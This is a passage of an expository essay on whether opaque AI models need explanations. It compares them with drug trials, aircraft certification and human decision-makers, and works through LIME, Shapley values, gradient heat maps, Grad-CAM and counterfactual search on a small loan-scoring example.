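Medicine has good reason to put trials before theory, because an explanation can be plausible and widely accepted but still wrong, and patients can suffer for it. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Trials eventually showed that this was false, but by then many women had undergone a more damaging operation than they needed. Researchers also expected vitamin supplements to help prevent cancer, but they stopped one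 large trial of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A early because participants who took the supplements had more lung cancer and a higher death rate than those who did not. About half of the drugs that reach the last stage of trials fail there, even though their makers usually have a theory of why they should work.

Defenders of opaque models in medicine argue that doctors already make many decisions nobody can fully explain, and that where knowledge of causes is poor, careful testing protects patients better than a theory does. They add that if a less accurate model misses more disease, choosing it because it is easier to understand leads to deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, report that some writers therefore call the preference for interpretable models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley and colleagues respond that a model helps patients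 only if doctors adopt it and interpret its output well, so a preference for accurate black boxes could itself be a lethal prejudice. Finding out which preference leads to more deaths requires comparing how doctors perform with each kind of model, which accuracy on test data alone does not measure.

The drug comparison also sets a higher standard than many models meet. In a randomised trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and not to others, then compare what happens to them. A typical validation study shows only whether a model's predictions match recorded outcomes, not whether patients do better when doctors use the model. Serious defenders of the comparison accept this and want developers to test models prospectively against standard care, state which uses they have tested a model for, as a drug's label does, and keep auditing it afterwards.

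The pneumonia model that gave asthma patients a lower risk of death could have helped a hospital find patients who were likely to die despite standard care. On this account, the danger was in using it for a task nobody had validated it for, and the hospital needed a clear statement of what the data could support, not a readable model. But someone has to recognise the data's limits before they can write such a statement.

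### Aircraft and the limits of testing

No single person understands all of a modern airliner. Different engineers understand the engines, the wings, the electrical system and the software, and they rely on one another much as Hardwig's physicists do. The passenger relies on all of them and on the regulator that certified the design.

Certification, however, depends heavily on their understanding. In the United States, the maker of a large airliner must show the Federal Aviation Administration that a catastrophic failure is "extremely improbable". The agency's guidance puts this at about one in a billion flight hours or less. Test flights alone could never establish such a rate. If catastrophic failures occurred at random once every billion hours, the chance of seeing none in T hours would be

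e^(−T / 1,000,000,000)

If an aircraft type had catastrophic failures at the limit of one per billion flight hours, the chance of seeing none would fall to 5 percent only after about 3 billion hours. A thousand aircraft would have to fly non-stop for about 340 years without a catastrophe before anyone could be 95 percent confident, from flying alone, that the rate was below the limit. Engineers instead work out how parts can fail, how one failure can lead to another, and how likely each combination is. For the most critical software, developers must also trace the code back to written requirements. They can do this because they know what each part is for and how it connects to the others.

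The aircraft example therefore supports the claim that passengers need no explanation, but not the claim that nobody does. Passengers can do without one because other people understand the aircraft and have used that understanding to establish a level of safety that performance data could not. If a model is allowed one error in a hundred cases, testers can gather enough cases to measure its performance directly. The aircraft comparison supports the view that somebody should understand the model when it must almost never fail.

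The institutions can fail too, as they did with the Boeing 737 Max. In 2018, software on a Lion Air flight repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor was reporting the wrong angle. The crash killed all 189 people on board. The regulator had certified a design in which one bad sensor could set off this response. But investigators could identify the reliance on a single sensor, and engineers could change it. The same investigation would be much harder if the fault lay in a pattern spread over millions of learned weights.

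Inspectors have tried to build a comparable system for learned models. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder et al., 2021) sets out a certification procedure developed by the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria and a university institute in Linz. An independent auditor examines the software development, the data, the model's performance, data protection and ethical questions. In 2021 the procedure covered only low-risk uses of models trained on cases with known answers, and its developers considered high-risk areas, such as autonomous robots working alongside people, still some time away from certification. The statistical guarantees behind such an audit also assume no distribution shift, whereas an aircraft's certification covers storms, engine failures and other conditions that its makers deliberately looked for.

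### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may demand explanations of models partly because they overestimate how well they understand other things. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002). In their first experiment, 16 Yale graduate students learned to use a seven-point scale and then rated how well they understood 48 items, mostly devices. Next they wrote detailed, step-by-step explanations of how several of the devices worked, including a zipper, a flush toilet, a cylinder lock and a helicopter, and after each attempt they rated their original understanding again. They later answered a question that required real knowledge of the mechanism and gave another rating.

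The ratings fell once the students had tried to explain the devices. Rozenblit and Keil called the initial overconfidence an illusion of explanatory depth, and found it again among undergraduates and at a less selective university. Ratings fell less when people had to supply facts, such as countries' capitals, and hardly at all when they described film plots or procedures they knew, so the effect was not simply general overconfidence. Rozenblit and Keil suggested that people mistake being able to see a device's parts for knowing how the parts work together.

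These experiments weaken the intuition that opaque models are an exception in a world people otherwise understand. They do not show that people are justified in relying on zippers and toilets, because that depends on how well the devices work. They also raise a problem for using explanations to remedy opacity, since someone who reads a short list of a model's inputs may get the same false sense of understanding.

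The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society publication, describes a related illusion about other people. Researchers argue that people "delude" themselves that they understand human decision-makers, and conclude that holding more accurate algorithms to higher standards of transparency than less accurate humans may harm society. The magazine notes that this conclusion depends on the algorithms being more accurate, which someone would have to establish separately for hiring, healthcare and punishment.

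### Human minds and the charge of a double standard

*How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay in Scientific American, gives the popular form of the contrast between people and AI. A driver who must choose between hitting a child and swerving into a crash can explain the choice afterwards, but a self-driving car with trillions of parameters cannot. The essay says that the driver's explanation supports trust, but a good deal of psychological research casts doubt on how accurate such explanations are.

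The classic evidence comes from Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when asked whether position might have had an effect. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about what causes it rather than by observing their own thinking. Researchers who study models would call the shoppers' explanations plausible but unfaithful. The shoppers were making a trivial choice with no real reasons behind it, so the study does not show that doctors or judges are usually wrong about why they reached a considered decision.

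In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues use research of this kind to accuse some advocates of explainable AI of a double standard. Nobody asks judges for a record of their brain activity. Judges explain their decisions in terms of beliefs, aims and the weight of different factors, and may leave out influences they don't know about. Appeal courts also rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was believable, so some of the most important human judgements escape review. Zerilli and colleagues do not oppose a right to explanation, but they object to requiring a detailed account of a model's internal workings when people would accept much less from a human. An insurance model could tell drivers how much their age, experience and night driving affected their premium, which is roughly what a human underwriter would say.

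They also doubt that requiring a group to give reasons guarantees good reasoning. They cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and colleagues in which people in a photocopier queue were more willing to let someone in if the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the empty reason worked for a request to copy 5 pages but made no difference for 20. People apparently paid more attention when more was at stake.

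Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, reduces the double-standard charge to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument because the concern is that AI is opaque in a very different way from humans, not that it lacks a transparency they have. People have bodies and childhoods like a judge's and live in the same social world, so they have some idea of how tiredness, prejudice or a sympathetic defendant might lead the judge to a wrong decision, but they have no comparable experience of how an image model fails.

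Other critics accept that human and machine decisions may be equally opaque today and still defend a double standard. Developers can choose and change a model's design, which nobody can do with a judge's brain. They argue that this control brings greater responsibility, so engineers should examine a model more closely where they can do so at a reasonable cost, even though neuroscientists cannot do the same for a judge. In the Lion Air crash, it would have been useless to say that the system "believed" the nose was too high, because engineers had to know that this conclusion depended on one sensor. Another difference is that people have a right to mental privacy, which models lack.

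These critics also question whether a model's output can always be explained in terms of reasons. An image classifier may depend on a complicated combination of pixel values that people have no word for. Any ordinary reason someone gave for its output would then be made up. The driver's age and night journeys in the insurance example are easy to discuss only because someone chose inputs that already had a meaning.

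The double-standard charge succeeds against anyone who rejects models merely because their reasoning is hidden but accepts human judgement without question. That does not mean both should be held to the low standard now applied to people. Zerilli and colleagues themselves say that a stricter standard for AI would probably be justified if AI became much more accurate and less discriminatory than humans. Evidence that human reasoning is also hidden could be a reason to check human decisions more carefully.

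### When nobody understands the system

The comparison with experts and aircraft often conflates different kinds of ignorance. *Deep opacity in AI* (Müller, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of opacity. Opacity is "shallow" if the person affected doesn't know how a system reached its output but the institution could find out, "standard" if the experts don't know either, and "deep" if even the experts could not possibly find out. A passenger's ignorance of an aircraft is shallow. A large neural network's opacity is at least standard, so drugs with no known mechanism are the closer comparison.

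Even when researchers can't explain how a drug works, they know its chemical structure and usually know how the body absorbs and removes it, how its effect changes with the dose, and which organs it can damage. A doctor who knows that the kidneys clear a drug will be careful with a patient whose kidneys are failing, even if no trial included such patients. This partial understanding is often enough to predict where problems will arise. Developers of an opaque model could similarly aim to learn which inputs it depends on and where its accuracy drops, even if they can't explain every output.

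### When the evidence no longer fits the cases

Distribution shift can make a model's track record a poor guide to how it will perform. Drug trials have the same weakness, since patients in ordinary clinics are often older and sicker than trial participants, and doctors have to judge whether the results carry over. They can base that judgment on what they know about the body. A model, however, may depend on record-keeping habits or the make of a scanner, which can differ between hospitals even when the patients are alike. Durán and Jongsma acknowledge that a system's reliability varies between institutions, and cite the cancer-treatment adviser Watson for Oncology as an example.

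Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that opacity in healthcare is a problem insofar as it may prevent a model from working in new settings or prevent clinicians and the model from making good decisions together. A hospital could respond by testing the model on its own patients and monitoring it in use. That works well when many outcomes are known quickly. But a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. In such cases, performance data may reveal a failure only after the damage is done, and some understanding of what the model depends on could provide an earlier warning.

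### One error across many decisions

Human mistakes are partly independent, so someone wrongly refused by one person may be accepted by another. Suppose five lenders each wrongly refuse 10 percent of good applicants, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only one good applicant in 100,000 will be refused by all five. If all five use the same model, one in ten will, because applying to another lender produces the same decision. Each lender's error rate is the same in both cases, so an ordinary validation report would not show the difference.

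Zerilli and colleagues reply that some humans also make decisions that affect very many people. A supreme court's ruling, for example, binds a whole country. They conclude that the standard of transparency should rise with the stakes, whoever or whatever makes the decision. This fairly answers the claim that scale justifies a special rule for machines, but it still implies strict scrutiny of any model that decides millions of cases. Scale also makes errors easier to correct, because a developer who finds one in a shared model can fix it everywhere at once, while retraining a million loan officers would take much longer. Explanation may help find the error, but so may an audit that compares results across groups.

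### Someone who can answer

A person who makes a decision can hear an objection, reconsider and face consequences. Zerilli and colleagues think this has little bearing on transparency. Societies punish officials partly to restrain motives that lead people astray, and a machine has no such motives. But people also question decision-makers to give them new information. An applicant may point out a fact missing from the file, and a loan officer can see why it matters, whereas a model can respond only to facts its developer gave it an input for.

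Doctors are already responsible for using equipment they do not fully understand. Durán and Jongsma compare opaque models with MRI scanners, whose inner workings many physicians could not explain, and argue that physicians control and understand them well enough to be responsible for using them. The comparison is incomplete, since engineers do understand how the scanners work, but it shows that users can be responsible for a system without understanding it completely.

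Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, compares opaque AI to a working dog. Nobody can read the dog's mind, but a trained handler learns what it can do and when it is likely to fail, and takes responsibility for sending it in. Wood thinks people who use opaque AI in medicine and war should at first treat it similarly. He also separates trust in a system's performance from moral trust. A weapon may hit enemy vehicles very reliably while taking no account of civilians nearby, and another may miss more targets because its designers made it hold back. The first would have the better record of hits, so a handler also has to know whether a weapon takes account of civilians.

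## How the main explanation tools work

Most after-the-fact explanation tools systematically change a model's inputs and observe what happens to the output, which doesn't require understanding the model's internal workings. LIME fits a simple formula to a model's behaviour near one case. Shapley values divide an output among the inputs. Gradient heat maps mark the parts of an image to which a model is most sensitive, and counterfactual search looks for an input change that would have reversed a decision.

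The loan model is small enough to put through all of these by hand. These are its scores for the eight possible kinds of applicant:

| Sufficient income (A) | Low debt (B) | Stable job (C) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | refuse |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 30 | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 40 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 50 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 60 | refuse |
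| 1 | 1 | 0 | 80 | grant |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90 | grant |

The refused applicant in the calculations below is the one who scores 60, and the approved applicant is the one who scores 90.

### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). "Model-agnostic" means that the tool works with any model, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. "Local" refers to the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply around one case, as a winding road is nearly straight over a few metres.

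LIME first splits the case into pieces a person can recognise, such as the words of a document or patches of similar pixels in a photograph. It then makes many copies of the case with random pieces missing (in a photograph, the missing patches turn grey), runs the model on each copy and records the output. Finally, LIME fits a weighted sum of the pieces to the recorded outputs, giving more importance to copies that differ less from the original. The user sees a short list of pieces, each with a number for how much it counts for or against the output.

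In symbols, let f be the model, x the case and g a candidate for the simple formula. LIME chooses the g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

The term Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues apply it by ruling out any formula with more than a fixed number of pieces. The term L measures how badly g imitates the model on the altered copies z:

L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

π(z) = e^(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

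D(x, z) is the distance between the original and the copy, and σ sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with that distance.

With only eight possible applicants, the loan model needs no random sampling. Take the refused applicant, let D² be the number of facts on which another applicant differs, and choose σ so that each difference halves the weight. The refused applicant then has weight 1, someone who differs in one fact has weight 1/2, and so on. The best-fitting formula is

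Score ≈ 15.6 + 36.7A + 23.3B + 10C

This formula assigns 23.3 points to low debt, although low debt would raise this applicant's score by 30. A weighted sum cannot include the combined term 20AB, so the figure falls between the 30 points that low debt adds for neighbours with sufficient income and the 10 it adds for those without. The formula also puts the applicant's own score at 62.2 instead of 60.

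The compromise depends on the size of the neighbourhood. LIME would attribute 28.2 points to low debt if each difference cut an applicant's weight to a tenth, and 20 points if all eight applicants counted equally. The model doesn't determine which neighbourhood is right, so whoever runs LIME has to choose one.

Even an approximate explanation can expose a serious fault. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it classified 94 percent of the held-out posts correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The held-out posts had the same quirks, so testing on them could not reveal the problem. On web pages from other sources,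 the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 percent.

The choice of pieces limits what LIME can find. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch of the picture is responsible for the label, so removing patches cannot explain it. In text, LIME only removes words, so it cannot show that adding a word would have changed the result. Even near the case being explained, the model may also be too complicated for a simple formula to fit well. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and reporting the result to the user.

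A list for one case gives little information about how the model handles other cases. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore added a procedure that selects a small set of cases whose explanations together cover as many of the important inputs as possible, with little repetition.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed Shapley values in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. To explain a model's output, researchers treat the inputs as the participants and the output as the proceeds. The calculation starts from a comparison case, called the baseline. It switches the inputs one at a time to their values in the case being explained, and records how much each switch changes the output. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the changes for each input.

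For the approved applicant, a baseline with all three inputs set to zero scores 20. The inputs can be added in six orders. Low debt adds 10 points in the three orders where it comes before sufficient income and 30 in the three where it comes after, so its Shapley value is the average, 20. Sufficient income adds 30 points before low debt and 50 after it, which averages 40. The stable job always adds 10. The three values add up to 70, the difference between the applicant's score of 90 and the baseline's 20.

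The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the Shapley value of input i, n is the number of inputs, and S is a group of inputs that does not include i. The sum runs over all such groups. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. For low debt, S can be empty, contain income, contain the job or contain both. The fractions are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3, and the gains from adding low debt are 10, 30, 10 and 30, so the weighted sum is again 20.

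The usual argument for Shapley values is that no other method satisfies all four of these conditions, or axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the difference from the baseline. The dummy axiom gives nothing to an input that the model ignores. Symmetry gives equal shares to two inputs that play the same role and have the same values. Linearity requires that if one model is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs. These axioms let us read the approved applicant's Shapley values from the loan formula. The term 30A gives income 30 points, 10B gives low debt 10 and 10C gives the job 10. Income and low debt play the same role in 20AB, so each gets 10 more. Splitting those 20 points equally is reasonable, but it is a convention, because neither fact earns them without the other.

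Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several explanation methods together under the name SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations). They started from three somewhat different conditions: the shares must reproduce the output exactly, a missing input must get no share, and if a model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination, that input's share must not fall. They proved that only Shapley values meet all three, and that LIME with its usual settings can break the first or third. In the loan example, LIME breaks the first because its formula gives 62.2 for a score of 60.

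### The baseline is a choice

For the refused applicant, with all zeros as the baseline, the Shapley values are 30 for income, 0 for debt and 10 for the job. The calculation attributes none of the refusal to debt because neither the applicant nor the baseline has low debt, so replacing the baseline's value with the applicant's changes nothing. With the approved applicant as the baseline, the values are 0, −30 and 0, and they attribute the refusal entirely to debt.

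Both results are correct. The first explains why the applicant scores 40 points above someone with nothing in their favour, and the second explains why they score 30 points below someone who got the loan. A refused applicant almost certainly wants the second comparison. If the bank reported only the first, its explanation would be accurate but would omit the one fact that could have changed the decision.

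A tool can also compare the case with many others and average the results. If all eight kinds of applicant count equally, the average score is 50, and the refused applicant's Shapley values are 17.5 for income, −12.5 for debt and 5 for the job. The debt value averages comparisons in which debt contributes nothing with others in which it lowers the score by 20 or 30 points.

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) connect this to psychological research on contrastive explanation, the idea that people who ask why something happened usually mean why it happened instead of something else. They recommend that developers decide which contrast matters, then choose comparison cases that fit it, before calculating anything.

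### What to put in place of a missing input

Most models cannot run with an input left blank, so a tool has to replace any input it leaves out. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes three popular ways to do this. The baseline method, used in the loan calculations, inserts a fixed value. The marginal method draws values from the data regardless of the known inputs. The conditional method draws them only from cases that match the known inputs. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) also lists a causal version, which generates the values that would follow if someone deliberately set the known inputs.

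Merrick and Taly show how much this matters with an imaginary moving company. Half of the applicants are men who are good at lifting, 40 percent are men who are not, and 10 percent are women who are not. One hiring model accepts every man and rejects every woman. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.9, which leaves 0.1 to divide between his sex and his lifting ability. The marginal method gives all of it to his sex, as one would expect. The conditional method gives 0.05 to each because every good lifter in this data is a man, so knowing that someone lifts well makes a hire certain even though the model doesn't use lifting ability.

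A regulator who checked the company with the conditional method would see a model that seemed to weigh sex and strength equally. The error can also go the other way and make a lawful model look unlawful. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a model on ten facts about each of 442 diabetes patients, and the model used only three of the facts. The conditional method still gave shares to the other seven, while the baseline method gave them zero. They also found that if every value in a case is unique in the data, the conditional method gives all inputs equal shares. This happens because whichever input comes first narrows the matching cases to one and so gets the whole difference, and each input comes first equally often.

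The marginal method can require a model to score cases that never occur, and a complex model's output for such cases may be meaningless. In the moving company example, the model has to score a woman who is good at lifting, though the data contain none. *InstaSHAP* cites findings that the baseline and marginal methods overemphasise a model's algebra at the expense of statistical patterns in the data. The choice of method therefore depends on what a person wants to explain. The conditional method is the natural choice for measuring how much information an input carries about the output, including information it shares with other inputs, but it is a poor guide to whether a formula uses that input.

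In practice, the name SHAP covers both methods. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the conditional method, but their general-purpose program simplifies the calculation by assuming independent inputs, which amounts to using the marginal method. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of methods makes the proof of uniqueness "meaningless". Each version is the only one that satisfies the axioms for its own definition of a missing input, and the axioms don't determine which definition to use.

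### The cost of exact Shapley values

An exact calculation has to consider every group of inputs. Each additional input doubles the number of groups, so 3 inputs form 8 groups and 20 form more than a million. If the tool fills in missing values from the data, it also has to run the model on many filled-in cases for each group.

The simplest shortcut is to sample some of the orders at random and average over those. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP works more like LIME. It switches random groups of inputs on and off, runs the model, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The difference is in the weights. LIME's depend on a distance that the user picks, while in Kernel SHAP a sample with k of M inputs switched on has the weight

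(M − 1) / [ (M choose k) × k × (M − k) ]

where "M choose k" is the number of groups of k inputs. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, the regression yields Shapley values. The weight is infinite when all or none of the inputs are on, which forces the fitted formula to match the model exactly for the case itself and for the starting point.

Shapley values can be calculated faster for some models. If a model is a plain weighted sum and its inputs are independent, the Shapley value of an input is its weight times the difference between its value and its average value. TreeSHAP is an efficient method for models built from decision trees. *Explanation Shift* (2023) uses it for such models, but warns readers to distinguish theoretical Shapley values from the programs that approximate them. Any method that samples also introduces random error. Merrick and Taly criticise existing tools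 for reporting shares without a margin of error, and show how to calculate one.

### Heat maps for images

A 100-by-100-pixel photograph has 10,000 inputs, so going through them in a single order takes 10,000 runs of the model. Heat maps based on gradients take much less computation. A gradient shows how fast the output changes when each input changes slightly. If the loan inputs could vary smoothly between 0 and 1, the gradient for the refused applicant would be 30 for income, 30 for low debt and 10 for the job. LIME's weights approach the same numbers as its neighbourhood shrinks.

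Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this idea to show which pixels mattered to an image network. The user enters a photograph and picks a class, such as "dog". The computer then works backward through the network from that class's score, finding the gradient for every pixel in one pass. Training uses the same backward calculation to adjust the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed. A colour pixel has three values, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest of the three gradients, ignoring the sign. In the resulting picture, bright spots mark the pixels where a slight change would affect the score most. Without the signs, the picture does not show whether making a pixel lighter would raise or lower the score.

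A gradient measures only the effect of slight changes to an input, so it can miss an input that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises steadily from 0 to 1 as its one input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, so a gradient map would show that the input did not matter, even though the output depends entirely on it. The bank's yes-or-no decision has the same problem, because someone who scores 90 would still get the loan after a slight change to any input.

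Their solution, integrated gradients, brings back a baseline x′. It follows a straight line from the baseline to the case x and averages the gradient along the way:

share of input i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average gradient for i between x′ and x

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is 1/2 and the distance is 2, so the input's share is 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the whole rise in the output. The shares always add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline. For the approved loan applicant, with a baseline of all zeros, the shares are 40, 20 and 10, the same as the Shapley values.

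Integrated gradients and Shapley values can give different results. Suppose that a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is zero for both, and the inputs are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the inputs. Shapley values give each input half, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed from the baseline to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues say that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. The practical advantage of integrated gradients is that they need only 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

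The suggested baseline for photographs is a black image. The formula multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's distance from the baseline, so a black pixel always gets a share of zero. If a model recognised an animal by its black ears, the map would leave the ears blank. Debt gets no blame for the same reason when the baseline doesn't have low debt either.

Pixel-level maps are often too scattered to read, and may barely change with the class. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found that a fine-grained gradient map for a photograph of a cat and a dog looked nearly the same for "cat" as for "dog". Their method works on convolutional networks, which are image networks whose layers consist of small pattern detectors. Each detector in the last such layer produces a coarse grid, 14 by 14 cells in two widely used networks, showing where its pattern appears in the picture.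 Grad-CAM calculates the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell and averages it over each grid to get that detector's weight. It then multiplies each grid by its weight, adds the grids together, and sets negative totals to zero, since those regions probably belong to other classes.

The user sees a blurry patch of colour over the cat for the label "cat" and over the dog for the label "dog". The patch can show that the network used the region with the cat, but not why the network chose "tiger cat" over another breed. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore multiplied the patch by a fine-grained gradient map, which brought out the animal's stripes. A convincing picture may still misrepresent the network, so researchers have to test for this separately.

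### Counterfactual search

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed a kind of explanation that leaves the calculation aside. Their example is a statement that the bank refused a loan because the applicant's income was £30,000, and would have offered one at £45,000. To find such statements, a computer looks for an altered case x′ that minimises

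λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the output the person wants, and d is the distance between the original case and the altered one. λ sets how much it matters to reach y′, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. The software that adjusts a model's parameters during training can also run this search, holding the parameters fixed and adjusting the data instead.

With the loan model, one can try each change directly. Losing sufficient income would lower the refused applicant's score to 30, losing the stable job would lower it to 50, and having low debt would raise it to 90. The counterfactual explanation is therefore that the bank would have granted the loan if the applicant had had low debt.

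What counts as the nearest alternative depends on the distance measure. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the entrance exam, and then searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, the search preferred to change the grade average, which has a narrow range, over the exam score, which has a wide one. For a student with a grade average of 3.7, it proposed −1.6. It also invented values such as 0.9 for race, which the data recorded only as 0 or 1, until the researchers ran it separately for each valid value. Their preferred measure divides each change by how much that input typically varies:

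d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of input k from its own median. This measure also tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs, which shortens the explanation. The same student then kept the 3.7, and only the exam score changed, from 48 to 32.4. For the Black students in the sample, the search also changed race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

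The formula's squared error can also cause problems when the decision depends on a threshold. None of the eight loan applicants scores exactly 70. If y′ is 70, the squared error is 100 for the refused applicant's own score of 60, 100 for an approval at 80 and 400 for an approval at 90, so minimizing it does not favor an approval. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) replaces the squared error with a penalty that is zero once the output is safely past the threshold.

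Their tool, DiCE, also returns several counterfactuals at once, because the nearest one may be useless to the person who receives it. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it minimises

average penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × diversity

DiCE measures diversity by making a table with the entry 1 / (1 + distance) for every pair of counterfactuals and calculating its determinant, a single number derived from all the entries. For two counterfactuals, the determinant is 1 minus the square of their shared entry. It is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 if they are at a distance of 1, and closer to 1 the further apart they are.

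A diverse set of counterfactuals can still include bad advice. The only other kind of applicant approved has low debt but no stable job, so a second counterfactual for the refused applicant would be to pay off the debt and leave the job. DiCE lets users choose which inputs may change and set limits, such as a maximum income. Mothilal and colleagues note that DiCE may still suggest impossible changes, such as getting a higher degree while becoming younger, because it changes each input without regard to the others. They propose filtering out suggestions that break known causal rules.

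Wachter and colleagues deliberately did not use causal rules. Counterfactuals can help people spot mistakes in their records, and a clerk can mistype one figure without affecting any other. Causal rules matter more when someone plans to act on the advice, since working longer hours to pay off debt may also change a person's income.

A search like DiCE's can fail to find a change that exists. *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018) solved this problem for models that compare a weighted sum with a threshold. Its method finds the easiest change a person can make, given a list of possible changes and how difficult each one is. The list rules out any change in age, for example, and lets a person gain a doctorate but not lose one. A refused applicant might get three options: reduce five credit cards to three, cut debt from $3,250 to $1,000, or open both a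 savings account and a retirement account.

If no option exists, the method proves it. Suppose the refused loan applicant has a debt that can't be paid off early. The highest score without low debt is 60, so no change within the applicant's power leads to a loan. Ustun and colleagues point out that even a simple, fully public formula can leave people without recourse. They recommend checking before deployment that recourse exists and that the required changes are realistic. If an applicant could get a loan only by raising their income from $50,000 to $1 million, the model would technically offer recourse, but few people could use it.

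### Different answers about one refusal

For the applicant who scored 60, the tools give these results:

| Tool | Question | Sufficient income | Low debt | Stable job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all zeros | Why 60 and not 20? | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| Shapley values, all eight applicants | Why 60 and not the average of 50? | 17.5 | −12.5 | 5 |
| Shapley values, approved applicant | Why 60 and not 90? | 0 | −30 | 0 |
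| LIME, weight halves with each difference | Which weighted sum best fits similar applicants? | 36.7 | 23.3 | 10 |
| Gradient | How fast does the score rise with each input? | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Counterfactual search | What is the smallest change that leads to a loan? | no change | gain it | no change |

All of these numbers are correct for the same hidden formula, so two tools can give different results without either being broken, because they may measure different things. A reader can't interpret a statement such as "income contributed 30 points" without knowing what the tool measured, the baseline and, for LIME, the size of the neighbourhood.

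The developer or the institution usually makes these choices, not the person affected. So a bank has some freedom to choose what its explanations emphasise without changing the model or saying anything untrue. A regulator could reduce this freedom by fixing the comparison in advance, for example by requiring lenders to explain every refusal by comparing the applicant with people who only just qualified for a loan.

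### Tools in use in 2025 and 2026

Recent papers show which tools researchers treat as standard, but they are weaker evidence of which ones banks and hospitals use. Shapley values are the leading tool for data in tables. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional method as standard, although its main difficulty is that the dependence between inputs is usually unknown and a program has to estimate it. TreeSHAP suits models built from many decision trees, while Kernel SHAP and LIME work with any model.

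Grad-CAM works with image networks that have convolutional layers or something similar. Integrated gradients work with networks for images, text or tables, but not with collections of decision trees, whose outputs change in steps and have no useful gradient. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of methods for medicine, describes the counterfactual tool DiCE as well suited to finance and healthcare. It also covers CFNOW, a counterfactual tool for tables, images and text that first finds any change that reverses the classification and then improves on it.

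The tools also differ in who can run them. An outsider who can only submit cases and see the results can use LIME, Kernel SHAP or a simple counterfactual search, if the institution allows enough queries. Gradient methods need access to the network itself, so only the company can run them if it keeps its network secret.

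## Tests of whether explanation tools describe the model correctly

We could check every explanation of the loan model against its formula, but a real opaque model has no known correct explanation to check against, as Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) note in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

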